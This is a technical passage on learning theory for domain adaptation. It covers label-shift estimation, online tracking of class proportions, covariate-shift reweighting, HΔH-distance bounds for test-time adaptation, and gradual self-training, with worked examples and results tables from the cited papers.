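Label shift is plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the new class proportions by counting a fixed model's predictions. The prediction $\hat y$ depends only on the input, and the inputs within each class follow the same distribution as before. The model therefore gives each answer as often within each class as it did on the source:

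$$P_t(\hat y = i \mid y = j) = P_0(\hat y = i \mid y = j) = C_{ij}.$$

The table of these rates, $C$, is the confusion matrix, which the operator measures on held-out labelled source data. Let $q_t$ be the vector of true class proportions at step $t$ and $v_t$ the vector of predicted ones. Adding up over the classes gives

$$v_t = C\,q_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_t = C^{-1}v_t.$$

The model can be biased or inaccurate, as long as $C$ is invertible. With two classes, a true-positive rate $a$ and a false-positive rate $b$, a true positive share $\pi$ produces a predicted share $v = a\pi + b(1-\pi)$, and therefore

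$$\pi = \frac{v-b}{a-b}.$$

Suppose the model flags 90% of true positives and 20% of true negatives, and 55% of a new batch comes out positive. The true share is then (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 50%. The model's error rate on the new domain follows too: it misses 10% of one half and wrongly flags 20% of the other, so it errs on 15% of inputs. For any other model $\theta$, the same argument gives

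$$R_t(\theta) = \sum_k q_t(k)\,R_0^k(\theta),$$

where $R_0^k(\theta)$ is its risk on source examples of class $k$.

A real batch gives only an estimate of $v$, and dividing by $a-b$ magnifies the estimate's error. The table compares this model with a weak one whose rates are 0.55 and 0.45, on 1,000 inputs of which half are expected to be positive.

| | Rates 0.90 and 0.20 | Rates 0.55 and 0.45 |
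|---|---|---|
| Expected share of predicted positives | 55% | 50% |
| Divisor $a-b$ | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Standard error of the predicted share | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error of the estimated true share | 2.2 points | 15.8 points |
| Estimated true share if the predicted share is 3 points too high | 54% | 80% |

The weak model needs about 50 times as many inputs for the same precision. Errors in the confusion matrix also have a larger effect on its estimate. If the operator measures the weak model's true-positive rate as 0.57 instead of 0.55, the estimate falls from 50% to 42%, and more unlabelled inputs won't correct this error.

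Lipton and colleagues prove a bound for any number of classes $K$. With $n$ labelled source examples and $m$ unlabelled target inputs, the estimated ratios $w_k = q_t(k)/q_0(k)$ satisfy, with high probability,

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{K\log m}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, written with joint probabilities of prediction and label. It does the job of the divisor $a-b$, and it is zero if the model can't tell some classes apart. Their algorithm makes no correction when $\sigma$ is below a threshold. They also warn that correcting for a shift that hasn't happened can damage a classifier, and they suggest testing for a change in the predictions first.

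Once the operator has the proportions, Bayes' rule corrects the model's output:

$$P_t(y\mid x) \propto \frac{q_t(y)}{q_0(y)}\,P_0(y\mid x).$$

If positives rise from 10% to 50% of cases, the correction raises a source-model probability of 0.30 to 0.79. Unlike the counting step, this correction needs accurate source probabilities. Numerical labels have no finite confusion matrix to invert, so *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) estimates the ratio of label densities instead.

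### Class proportions that keep changing

Batches in a stream may be small. With ten inputs, even the stronger model above gives a standard error of 22 points. Averaging over earlier batches reduces this noise, but those batches may have had different class proportions.

In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues put the estimated proportions into the risk formula:

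$$\hat R_t(\theta) = \sum_k \big[C^{-1}\hat v_t\big]_k\,\hat R_0^k(\theta).$$

This estimate is unbiased if the source sample is large enough to treat $C$ and the per-class risks as known. For example, with the stronger model and batches of one input, a positive prediction gives an estimated share of (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14, and a negative one gives −0.29. Neither is a possible share, but positive predictions occur 55% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.55 × 1.14 − 0.45 × 0.29 = 0.50, the correct value.

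After each batch, the learner takes a step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of the estimated risk $\hat R_t$. A negative weight on a class lowers the estimated risk as the loss on that class rises, so $\hat R_t$ may not be convex in the parameters even when the true risk is. Bai and colleagues show that convexity of the true risk is enough for their guarantee, because the gradient steps are correct on average.

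How well this works depends on how much the proportions move, which the paper measures by

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\|q_t-q_{t-1}\|_1.$$

A positive share that moves from 20% to 50% adds 0.6 to $V_T$, since each of the two classes changes by 0.3. With step size $\eta$, the expected dynamic regret is at most of order

$$\eta T + \frac1\eta + \sqrt{\frac{V_T T}{\eta}}.$$

The first term comes from the noise in each batch, which large steps amplify. The other two arise because a learner taking small steps is slow to leave its starting point and slow to follow changes. Unless the stream is almost stationary, the best $\eta$ is of order $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, which gives regret of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

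The best step size depends on $V_T$, which the operator doesn't know, so the algorithm, ATLAS, runs several learners at once, each with twice the step size of the one before. It averages their parameters, giving more weight to learners with a lower total estimated risk so far. A stream of 10,000 batches needs nine learners, and the regret has the same order as with the best step size.

Dividing the regret bound by $T$ gives a bound on average regret of order $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$. If the total movement $V_T$ stays fixed, halving this bound takes a stream eight times as long. If the proportions jump about $\sqrt T$ times, the bound shrinks only as $T^{-1/6}$, and reducing it tenfold takes a stream a million times as long. If they jump at every batch, $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound doesn't shrink.

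The comparison model in this bound is the one with the lowest true risk for each batch, chosen from a fixed class of models. The bound holds in expectation for a convex training loss such as cross-entropy, so it doesn't directly bound the error rate.

When earlier class proportions recur, a second version of the algorithm can do better by using past batches to predict the next proportions. Its regret is of order $(V_T G_T T)^{1/3}$, where $G_T$ measures how badly those predictions fit. This is never of a worse order than the original bound, because $G_T$ grows at most linearly with $T$.

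### Tracking the proportions instead of retraining

Baby and colleagues leave the classifier's parameters alone and only reweight its outputs by Bayes' rule. Let $L_t(q)$ be the loss at step $t$ when the classifier uses proportions $q$. If this loss changes by at most $G$ times the change in $q$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big[L_t(\hat q_t)-L_t(q_t)\big] \le G\sum_{t=1}^T\|\hat q_t-q_t\|_2.$$

The problem has become one of online regression, which means following a moving quantity from noisy measurements. Each measurement is $s_t = C^{-1}f_0(x_t)$, where $f_0(x_t)$ is the vector of class probabilities from the original model and $C$ now holds their average for each true class. The measurements are correct on average, but using each one alone would leave an error that never shrinks. Existing regression algorithms average over long windows when the proportions are steady and short ones when they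 move, without knowing $V_T$ in advance. Up to logarithmic factors, their total squared error is of order $T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum_t\|\hat q_t-q_t\| \le \sqrt{T\sum_t\|\hat q_t-q_t\|^2} \lesssim \sqrt{T\cdot T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}} = T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}.$$

This is the same rate as for ATLAS, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. Unlike ATLAS, the reduction doesn't require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, so the classifier can be a deep network or a random forest. The system can also discard the labelled source data after measuring the confusion matrix and the source proportions.

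In exchange, the comparison model is weaker. It is the *original* classifier reweighted with the true class proportions, and it may be far from the best available model. If the original classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated, reweighting may even make it worse than the frozen model.

Both groups tested their methods mainly on standard datasets with simulated label shift. When the class proportions of CIFAR-10 photographs switched at random between two settings, Bai and colleagues report an error of 20.8% for the frozen model, 15.9% for a single learner with a fixed step size and 15.0% for ATLAS. When the proportions changed slowly and steadily, the single learner did slightly better than ATLAS, with an error of 15.5% against 15.8%.

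Baby and colleagues ran 1,000 batches of ten inputs and held back fewer labelled examples for measuring the confusion matrix and updating models. The table gives their percentage error rates under random switching. The last column shows the error rate of a classifier reweighted with the true class proportions.

| Dataset | Frozen | ATLAS | Online regression | True proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
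| Synthetic | 8.6 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 13 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 13 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 15 | 12 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Scientific papers | 23 | 21 | 19 | 7.7 |

Online regression had the lowest error of the three practical methods on every dataset. Its advantage over ATLAS is partly due to the small held-back sample, since ATLAS improves with more labelled data to retrain on. On the digits, ATLAS did slightly worse than the frozen model, though within the variation between runs. After 1,000 batches, online regression's error was still 2 to 11 points higher than it would have been with known proportions. Under smoother, sinusoidal shift, an older method that averages all past estimates did about as well as online regression on most datasets.

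### Reweighting the inputs

Under covariate shift, the target risk is a weighted average of source losses:

$$R_t(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\big[r_t(x)\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\big], \qquad r_t(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_t$ are the input densities. This is importance weighting. Suppose 10% of a road-sign classifier's training pictures show fog, and it errs on 5% of clear pictures and 30% of foggy ones. Its source error is 7.5%. If fog rises to 60% of pictures, each foggy example gets a weight of 6 and each clear one a weight of 0.44, and the weighted error is 20%, which is the true error on the new domain.

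If the training set contained no foggy pictures, there would be none to reweight. A small overlap between training and test inputs also makes the estimate noisy, because the rare examples get very large weights. With 1,000 training pictures in the fog example, the 100 foggy ones carry 60% of the total weight, and the weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as an unweighted one from 265 pictures. Proofs therefore usually assume that the ratio $r_t(x)$ never exceeds some bound.

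The ratio is unknown, but a classifier trained to tell stream inputs from source inputs can estimate it. In an equal mixture of the two, foggy pictures from the stream outnumber those from the source by six to one, so the classifier should give a foggy picture a 6/7 probability of coming from the stream. The ratio equals the odds for that probability, 6/7 to 1/7, or 6 to 1.

*Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this to streams with as few as one input per step. Its algorithm trains several density ratio estimators on stretches of the stream that vary in length, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It then retrains the predictor on the source data, weighted by the estimated ratios.

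Their proof links three quantities. The average excess risk is at most a constant times the average error in the ratio, plus a term for the limited source sample. The ratio error is in turn at most of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{Reg}/T}$, where $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the dynamic regret of the ratio estimator on its own training loss. For logistic regression, that regret is of order $T^{1/3}V_T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a source-sample term, with $V_T$ now measuring the total movement of the input density. With $N_0$ labelled source examples, the average excess risk is therefore of order

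$$N_0^{-1/2} + \max\left\{\left(\frac{V_T}{T}\right)^{1/3},\;T^{-1/2}\right\}.$$

The rate in $V_T$ and $T$ is the same as under label shift, and the comparison is again with the best model in a fixed class at each step. But the proof also assumes that the logarithm of the true ratio is a linear function of chosen features. There is little reason to expect this assumption to hold exactly for images.

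In their experiments, the error rate depended on how much history was used to estimate the ratio. On a mixture of two digit datasets that switched back and forth, the frozen model misclassified 11.3% of inputs. Using the entire history raised the error rate to 13.7%, while their algorithm lowered it to 9.5%. They also trained on school yearbook photographs taken before 1945 and tested on later ones in date order. Their algorithm again had the lowest error, and the version that used all history began to fail after about 400 batches.

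### When covariate shift needs no adaptation

A model that gives the correct probability of every label for every input remains optimal under covariate shift, because the shift doesn't change those probabilities. Label shift does change them, so even a perfect source model needs correcting.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a version of this for models trained on finite data. A parametric model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true label probabilities. In that case, under regularity conditions, ordinary maximum likelihood on $n$ source examples has an excess risk on the target of order

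$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The matrices $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the Fisher information of the source and target inputs, which measures how strongly the data constrain each parameter. For a straight line through the origin, the trace is the mean squared input on the target divided by that on the source. If target inputs are typically twice as large, the excess risk is four times as high. Ge and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. They don't need a bounded density ratio, because a correct formula also holds for inputs outside the source data.

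Reweighting helps when the model cannot represent the true function. Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$, the model is a straight line, and source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The least-squares line is $x-1/6$. If all target inputs lie between 0.8 and 1, this line is off by up to 0.17 on them. A line fitted to that interval alone is off by at most 0.007 there, but by 0.81 at $x=0$. The best line therefore depends on where the inputs fall.

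Adaptation can help even when the model class contains the truth. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (Weill and Wang, 2026) studies such a class, one so flexible that training must penalise complexity. The best penalty depends on where the target inputs lie, since the source data may be sparse there. The method trains candidate models with different penalties on half the source data and a separate model on the other half. It then uses the separate model's predicted probabilities on the target inputs as pseudo-labels to choose among the candidates.

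It is unclear which case describes a deployed deep network. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, whereas Zhang and colleagues reply in effect that finite data limit a model's complexity and therefore its accuracy. The network in the Tent experiments clearly hadn't learned the right probabilities for badly corrupted photographs. But its training photographs were clean, so the overlap that importance weighting needs was probably missing too. The bounds in this section therefore don't explain why Tent helped.

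### When the fixed part moves

Suppose half the patients at a clinic are ill, and a new variant of the disease makes the scans of two sevenths of the ill patients look just like those of healthy patients. The model's true-positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.70, its false-positive rate stays at 0.20, and 45% of scans come out positive. The confusion-matrix formula still uses the old rates, so it estimates that (0.45 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 36% of patients are ill, instead of 50%. It also puts the model's error rate at 16%, when the true rate is 25%. More scans reduce the random variation in these estimates but don't remove the bias. In the online regression bound, a bias like this adds the same amount at every step, so the bound on average regret stops shrinking.

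Small violations of the assumption that only the class proportions change cause less error. Lecestre proves that if a small share of inputs comes from outside the known classes, the resulting error in the maximum-likelihood estimate of the proportions depends on the size of that share, not on what those inputs look like.

A failure of the covariate shift assumption may be undetectable from the inputs. In the earlier example of a lowered threshold for hypertension, the readings don't change, so every importance weight remains 1 and the estimated risk stays the same. But if 15% of patients have readings between the old and new thresholds, a model that was perfect now misclassifies 15% of all patients. Weill and Wang explicitly exclude such changes from their guarantees.

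Unlabelled target data can sometimes refute label shift, because under label shift the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes. Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the source examples by the estimated class ratios and checking whether their inputs then match the target inputs. A mismatch larger than sampling error counts against label shift. Checking only the classifier's predictions is a much weaker test. If the classifier predicts "positive" for 90% of positives and 20% of negatives, any share of positive predictions between 20% and 90% fits some class proportions.

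However, a match doesn't confirm label shift. In the clinic example, the scans follow exactly the distribution that label shift would produce if 36% of patients were ill, so no test on the scans can reveal the error. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* notes a similar limit for detection, where a change in the inputs implies a change in class proportions only if the distribution within each class is assumed to be fixed.

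Unlabelled data can't even refute covariate shift where the domains overlap, since covariate shift allows any distribution of inputs. They can show that the overlap is poor, but not whether the probability of each label given the input has changed. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that neither assumption can be verified without target labels.

Even a few labels can help. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) covers the case where an operator already has a proposed correction, perhaps from a regulator, and receives true outcomes one at a time. The method can confirm that the correction is consistent with those outcomes, but it doesn't estimate the size of the shift.

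## Bounds for future domains that resemble earlier ones

The bounds for label shift and covariate shift require one part of the domain to stay fixed. Another approach allows the whole domain to change and measures how far the new domain is from earlier ones. For example, the operator of a road-sign classifier that worked in last month's fog would like to bound its error in next month's fog before anyone labels the new pictures.

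A bound exists for future domains that resemble earlier ones, but it requires a small joint error as well as similar inputs. An operator can't check the joint error without labels.

### From one domain to another

The HΔH-distance and the joint error both appeared in the impossibility results. Let $D_P(h,h')$ be the probability that classifiers $h$ and $h'$ disagree on an input from $P$. The HΔH-distance $d(P,Q)$ is twice the largest difference between $D_P$ and $D_Q$ over pairs of classifiers in the class $\mathcal H$. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal H$ with the lowest sum of errors on $P$ and $Q$, and let the joint error $\lambda$ be that sum.

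Suppose we know the error of a classifier $h$ on $P$ and want to bound its error on $Q$. Whenever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + D_Q(h,h^*).$$

By the definition of the distance, moving from $Q$ to $P$ changes the disagreement by at most half of $d(P,Q)$:

$$D_Q(h,h^*) \le D_P(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d(P,Q).$$

When two classifiers disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so $D_P(h,h^*) \le R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$. Putting the three inequalities together gives

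$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac12 d(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

For example, if a model misclassifies 5% of inputs in one domain, the distance to the next is 0.06 and the joint error is 0.04, its error on the next domain is at most 5% + 3% + 4% = 12%, where the 3% is half the distance. The bound can be exact. In the earlier example with alternating points on a line, half the distance is 0.02 and the joint error is 0.98, so a classifier with no source errors has a target error of at most 1.00. The classifier that always predicts 0 has exactly this error.

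### A domain that has not arrived yet

Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, extend this argument to a stream. In active test-time adaptation, the system can ask a person to label a few of the inputs it receives. By step $t$ it has met the source domain $P_0$ and test domains $P_1,\dots,P_t$. It has $N$ labelled examples in total, and a share $\beta_i$ of them comes from domain $i$. The theorem concerns the classifier $\hat h$ that minimises a weighted error on these labelled examples,

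$$\hat R_w(h) = \sum_{i=0}^t w_i \hat R_i(h), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Let $F$ be a future domain, and suppose its distance from the nearest earlier domain, $P_k$, is at most $\delta_D$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_F(\hat h) \le R_F(h_F^*) + \sum_{i=0}^t w_i\Big[\hat d(P_i,P_k) + S_m + \delta_D + 2\lambda_i\Big] + 2C,$$

where

$$S_m = 4\sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{\beta_i}\Big)\frac{V\log(2N)+\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

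Here $V$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal H$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on nine features has VC dimension 10.

| Term | Meaning | What it takes to know it |
|---|---|---|
| $R_F(h_F^*)$ | Lowest error on $F$ of any classifier in the class | Labels from $F$ |
| $\hat d(P_i,P_k)$ | Estimated distance from domain $i$ to the earlier domain nearest $F$ | Unlabelled inputs from both |
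| $S_m$ | Allowance for estimating distances from $m$ unlabelled inputs per domain | $m$ and $V$ |
| $\delta_D$ | Limit on the distance from $P_k$ to $F$ | An assumption until inputs from $F$ arrive |
| $\lambda_i$ | Joint error of domain $i$ and $F$ | Labels from $F$ |
| $2C$ | Allowance for the limited number of labelled examples | $N$, $V$, weights and shares |

The proof applies the two-domain argument to each earlier domain. For any classifier, the errors on $P_i$ and $F$ differ by at most $\tfrac12 d(P_i,F)+\lambda_i$. Let $G$ be the weighted average of these gaps and $R_w$ the weighted average of the true errors. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so $d(P_i,F) \le d(P_i,P_k)+\delta_D$, which is how the resemblance to an earlier domain enters. The weighted training error of every classifier is also within $C$ of its true value, with high probability. Therefore

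$$R_F(\hat h) \le \hat R_w(\hat h) + C + G \le \hat R_w(h_F^*) + C + G \le R_F(h_F^*) + 2C + 2G.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\hat h$ has the lowest weighted training error. (The paper's formal definition of the distance prints a plus sign between the two disagreement probabilities, but the proof needs their difference.)

### What the theorem leaves out

The classifier in the theorem learns from labels, including any obtained at test time. Without test-time labels, all the weight is on the source domain, and $\hat h$ is the classifier with the lowest error on labelled source data, which is the frozen model. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that Tent or self-training has updated.

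The two-domain inequality applies to an updated model, but it bounds the model's error on the new domain using its error on the source. The frozen model already has roughly the lowest source error in the class, so unsupervised updating can hardly improve this bound and may loosen it.

Gui and colleagues also prove a smaller upper bound on error for active adaptation than for adaptation without labels. They represent adaptation without labels by putting a weight of 1 on the source, so the comparison is with the frozen model's bound. Because the proof compares only upper bounds, the errors themselves could be in the opposite order.

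The formula also shows when earlier exposure to a similar domain helps. Suppose the system encountered heavy fog last month but received no labels from it. The weight on that domain is zero, and the bound still includes the full distance from the labelled domains to the fog. Last month's inputs help to measure that distance but don't reduce it. With labels from the fog, some of the weight can move to that domain, whose distance to $P_k$ is zero.

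### Equal inputs with reversed labels

The distance uses only inputs, so it misses changes in the labels. If a future domain has the same inputs as an earlier one but every label is reversed, the distance is zero, and $\delta_D$ can be zero too. As before, every classifier's errors on two such domains sum to 1, so the joint error is 1. For a model with error 0.02 on the earlier domain, the two-domain bound is 1.02, and the true error is 0.98. The theorem counts the joint error twice, so its bound is above 2.

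Both bounds are vacuous, and the operator can't see from the inputs that anything has changed.

In a milder case, a fifth of the inputs have reversed labels. If the class contains a classifier that labels the rest correctly, the joint error is 20% and the bound is 22%. The true error is between 18% and 22%, depending on how many of the model's original mistakes were on inputs whose labels are now reversed. The bound is therefore informative when someone can justify the value used for the joint error.

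That is reasonable for some shifts. People can read road signs in both clear weather and fog, so a good rule for both exists. If the labels change meaning, as when the threshold for hypertension changes, a rule that works for both domains may not exist. The class $\mathcal H$ must also contain the good rule. Enlarging the class makes this more likely, but it can also increase the VC dimension and the distance, since more pairs of classifiers can disagree.

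The problem is common in this literature. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks most of the learning bounds it lists as having a term that nobody can estimate. These include every listed bound that uses the HΔH-distance or the Wasserstein distance.

### How many inputs the bound needs

Even with a small joint error, the bound may be vacuous because of the sampling term $S_m$. With VC dimension 10 and 95% confidence, 10,000 unlabelled inputs per domain give

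$$S_m = 4\sqrt{\frac{20\log(20{,}000)+\log 40}{10{,}000}} = 0.57,$$

and 1,000,000 give 0.07. Below about 2,800 inputs the term alone is above 1. For a single batch of 64 it is 5.0.

The next table adds favourable values for the other terms. It assumes 10,000 labelled examples, weighted in proportion to their shares.

| Term | 10,000 unlabelled inputs per domain | 1,000,000 unlabelled inputs per domain |
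|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error on the future domain | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Distance from labelled domains to the nearest earlier one | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Distance from there to the future domain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Twice a joint error of 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sampling term for unlabelled inputs | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Sampling term for labelled examples | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Bound on the error | 1.03 | 0.53 |

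The bound is vacuous with 10,000 inputs and limits the error to 53% with a million, in a case where some classifier has an error of only 2%.

Deep networks make this much worse. Gui and colleagues accept that the VC dimension of ResNet-18, the image network in most of their experiments, should be far larger than $m$. They argue that the bound is still meaningful because fine-tuning a pretrained network is roughly like learning with a small VC dimension, on a similar scale to $m$. However, if $V=m$, $S_m$ is above $4\sqrt{2\log(2m)}$, which is more than 4 for every sample size. A useful bound would need a VC dimension hundreds of times smaller than the number of unlabelled inputs.

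The guaranteed benefit of test labels is also small. If we treat the whole test stream as one domain, the excess risk relative to its best classifier is at most

$$w_0A + B\sqrt{\frac{w_0^2}{\beta_0}+\frac{(1-w_0)^2}{1-\beta_0}},$$

where $A$ is the distance plus $S_m$ plus twice the joint error, and $B$ is the allowance for a finite labelled sample. Less weight on the source reduces the first term, but it makes the result depend on a few test labels and so increases the second.

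Take a distance of 0.2, a joint error of 0.05, a million unlabelled inputs and 10,000 labelled examples. If all the labels come from the source, the bound is 0.51. If 300 of them come from the stream, the best source weight is 0.89 and the bound is 0.49. (The paper's formula for the best weight omits a factor $\beta_0(1-\beta_0)$ and would give a negative weight here.)

### What a few hundred labels achieved

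In experiments, labels helped far more than this. Gui and colleagues' algorithm, SimATTA, clusters uncertain inputs and obtains a label for a representative of each new cluster. It also uses the frozen model's very confident predictions as labels, and these examples stand in for the missing source data. In the theorem, they can count as a separate domain, but wrong labels increase the joint error with the real test domain.

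One test used PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles. The model was trained on photographs, then tested on art, cartoons and sketches, in that order. The table gives the error rates, in percent, measured as the images arrived.

| Method | Labels used | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0 | 40.6 | 72.0 | 57.1 |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | 0 | 31.9 | 35.2 | 45.4 |
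| Tent, one step per batch | 0 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 55.3 |
| SimATTA, budget of 300 | 223 | 23.1 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| SimATTA, budget of 500 | 358 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 23.7 |

The first 223 labels more than halved the frozen model's error on cartoons and sketches. Another 135 helped mainly on cartoons. On Office-Home, which has 65 object classes in four styles, the average error over the three test styles was 53% for the frozen model and 49% with recomputed statistics. SimATTA lowered it to 41% with up to 300 labels and 39% with up to 500.

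Part of this gain would have come from having labels, however the images were chosen. When Tent also received labels for up to 300 randomly chosen PACS images, its error on sketches fell from 55.3% to 35.6%. SimATTA still did better, but it also updates the whole network, whereas Tent updates only the normalisation layers.

The PACS results include errors on styles that had not arrived yet, the case the future-domain clause describes. After SimATTA had adapted to art with 75 labels, its error on the unseen cartoons was 51.9%, down from the frozen model's 72.0%, but its error on the unseen sketches was 67.2%, up from 57.1%. With 121 labels from art, the errors were 45.2% on cartoons and 53.6% on sketches. Labels from one new style therefore didn't reliably help on later ones. Recomputing the normalisation statistics, which needs no labels, did better on both cartoons and sketches.

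Gui and colleagues tested a qualitative prediction of the theory but did not compute the bound for these domains. They trained on 2,000 labelled PACS images, varying the source share and source weight. As the theory predicts, test loss was lowest when the source weight was close to the source share or slightly below it. This supports the trade-off, but not the size of the bound.

### When to ask for a label

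SimATTA can request labels from every batch, so the number of labels may keep growing with the stream. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) allows one label from only a chosen fraction of batches. It requests a label when a batch has many confident predictions compared with recent batches, on the theory that the model can then learn well from a correction. Within the batch, it picks the input whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model.

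Labelling one image in 20% of batches, or one in every 320 images with batches of 64, lowered error substantially. On ImageNet-R, a set of images unlike ordinary photographs, a ResNet-50's error fell from 58.0% to 53.9%. On a similar set, ImageNet-K, another network's error fell from 66.8% to 59.1%. Labelling one image in 60% of batches did nearly as well as labelling one in every batch.

On a long stream of corrupted photographs without resets, one label per batch gave an error of 53.3%, compared with 54.8% for SimATTA with three labels per batch and 56.9% for the best unsupervised method. Even with a label in every batch, however, the ResNet-50 still misclassified 97.7% of ImageNet-A images, compared with 99.8% for the best unsupervised method.

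Huzaifa and colleagues also found that active methods deteriorate sharply when labels arrive late, as they often would if a doctor or a laboratory had to supply them. Their streams mostly had a single kind of shift in each batch. They offer no bound on the error, so these savings in labels have been shown only on the streams they tested.

An operator could instead use the labels to measure the error. If someone labels 300 randomly chosen inputs from the new domain and the model was fixed beforehand, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true error is at most 7.1 percentage points above the observed error, with 95% confidence. This bound needs no assumption about distance, joint error or VC dimension. The labels collected by SimATTA and WISE-ATTA can't be used directly this way, because both methods are designed to choose unusual inputs.

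### Storing examples instead of retraining

A memory-based method leads to a different bound for unlabelled streams. *AdaNPC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stores the features and labels of the source examples, and classifies a new input by a vote among the $k$ stored examples with the most similar features. If the vote is confident enough, the method stores the new input with the winning label, so examples from the test stream can vote on later inputs. The network that computes the features can stay frozen.

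The analysis has three assumptions. Source examples must be reasonably dense around every target input, the probability of each label must change smoothly with the features, and few inputs may have nearly equal probabilities for the two labels. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of label 1 in the target domain. The share of neighbours voting for label 1 can differ from $\eta(x)$ because only $k$ neighbours vote, because they are some distance from $x$, or because the source domain has different label probabilities. With $n$ source examples and $p$ features, the total difference is, with high probability, at most of order

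$$\tau = k^{-1/4} + \left(\frac{k}{cn}\right)^{1/p} + \Delta,$$

where $c$ measures how well the source covers the target and $\Delta$ is the largest change in label probability at any target input.

A vote that is off by at most $\tau$ can pick the wrong label only where $\eta(x)$ is within $\tau$ of one half. Each such mistake adds at most $2\tau$ to the expected error. If such inputs have probability at most of order $\tau^\rho$, the excess risk relative to the best possible classifier is at most of order $\tau^{1+\rho}$. Under covariate shift, $\Delta$ is zero, and the bound shrinks to zero as the source sample grows, if $k$ grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

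However, it shrinks very slowly. On rotated handwritten digits, the best $k$ was about 10, for which $k^{-1/4}$ is already 0.56, and an error of one half in the vote makes the bound vacuous. The network for those digits has 128 features, so even without the constants, the distance term for 50,000 examples is $(10/50{,}000)^{1/128} = 0.94$. Halving this term would take $2^{128}$ times as many examples.

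The impossibility results rule out correcting a conditional shift with unlabelled data, so adding test inputs to the memory cannot by itself remove the shift term from the bound. If $k_s$ of the $k$ neighbours come from the source, the term seems to shrink to $(k_s/k)\Delta$, but this would contradict those results because it is zero when all the neighbours come from the stream.

The proof also assumes that the stored pseudo-labels match the true label probabilities on average. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption natural because AdaNPC stores only confident predictions. It fails under reversed labels, where the source neighbours vote confidently for the wrong answer and AdaNPC stores it. Later inputs then have neighbours from their own domain with wrong labels, so the error is close to 100% even though the shift term in the bound is zero.

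The assumption is more plausible when each domain differs only slightly from the previous one. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on upright digits and then tested it on digits rotated by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees in turn. They report that AdaNPC improved accuracy at 75 degrees by more than 50% over the frozen model, and they attribute the gain to the steady change in angle. Digits rotated by 15 degrees still resemble upright ones, so most of their pseudo-labels are probably right, and they can then serve as neighbours for digits at 30 degrees.

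## Guarantees for gradual shift through self-training

The AdaNPC experiment rotated the digits by 15 degrees at a time, so each set still resembled the one before. This setting is called gradual domain adaptation. A model starts with labelled data from a source domain, then receives unlabelled data from a series of intermediate domains leading to a target. Gradual self-training performs one round of self-training on each of these domains in turn.

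Suppose the inputs form two tight clusters on opposite sides of a circle, with the positives on the right and the negatives on the left. The clusters then rotate 180 degrees about the centre. The final inputs look exactly like the source inputs, but every label has reversed, as in the earlier impossibility example. The frozen model misclassifies every final input, so self-training on the final domain doesn't help, because all the pseudo-labels are wrong.

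Now suppose an unlabelled batch arrives after every 20 degrees of rotation. The current model labels each batch correctly, because such a small turn leaves both clusters on the correct side of its boundary. The next model fits these labels, so its boundary turns with the clusters. After nine batches, the model classifies the final domain perfectly.

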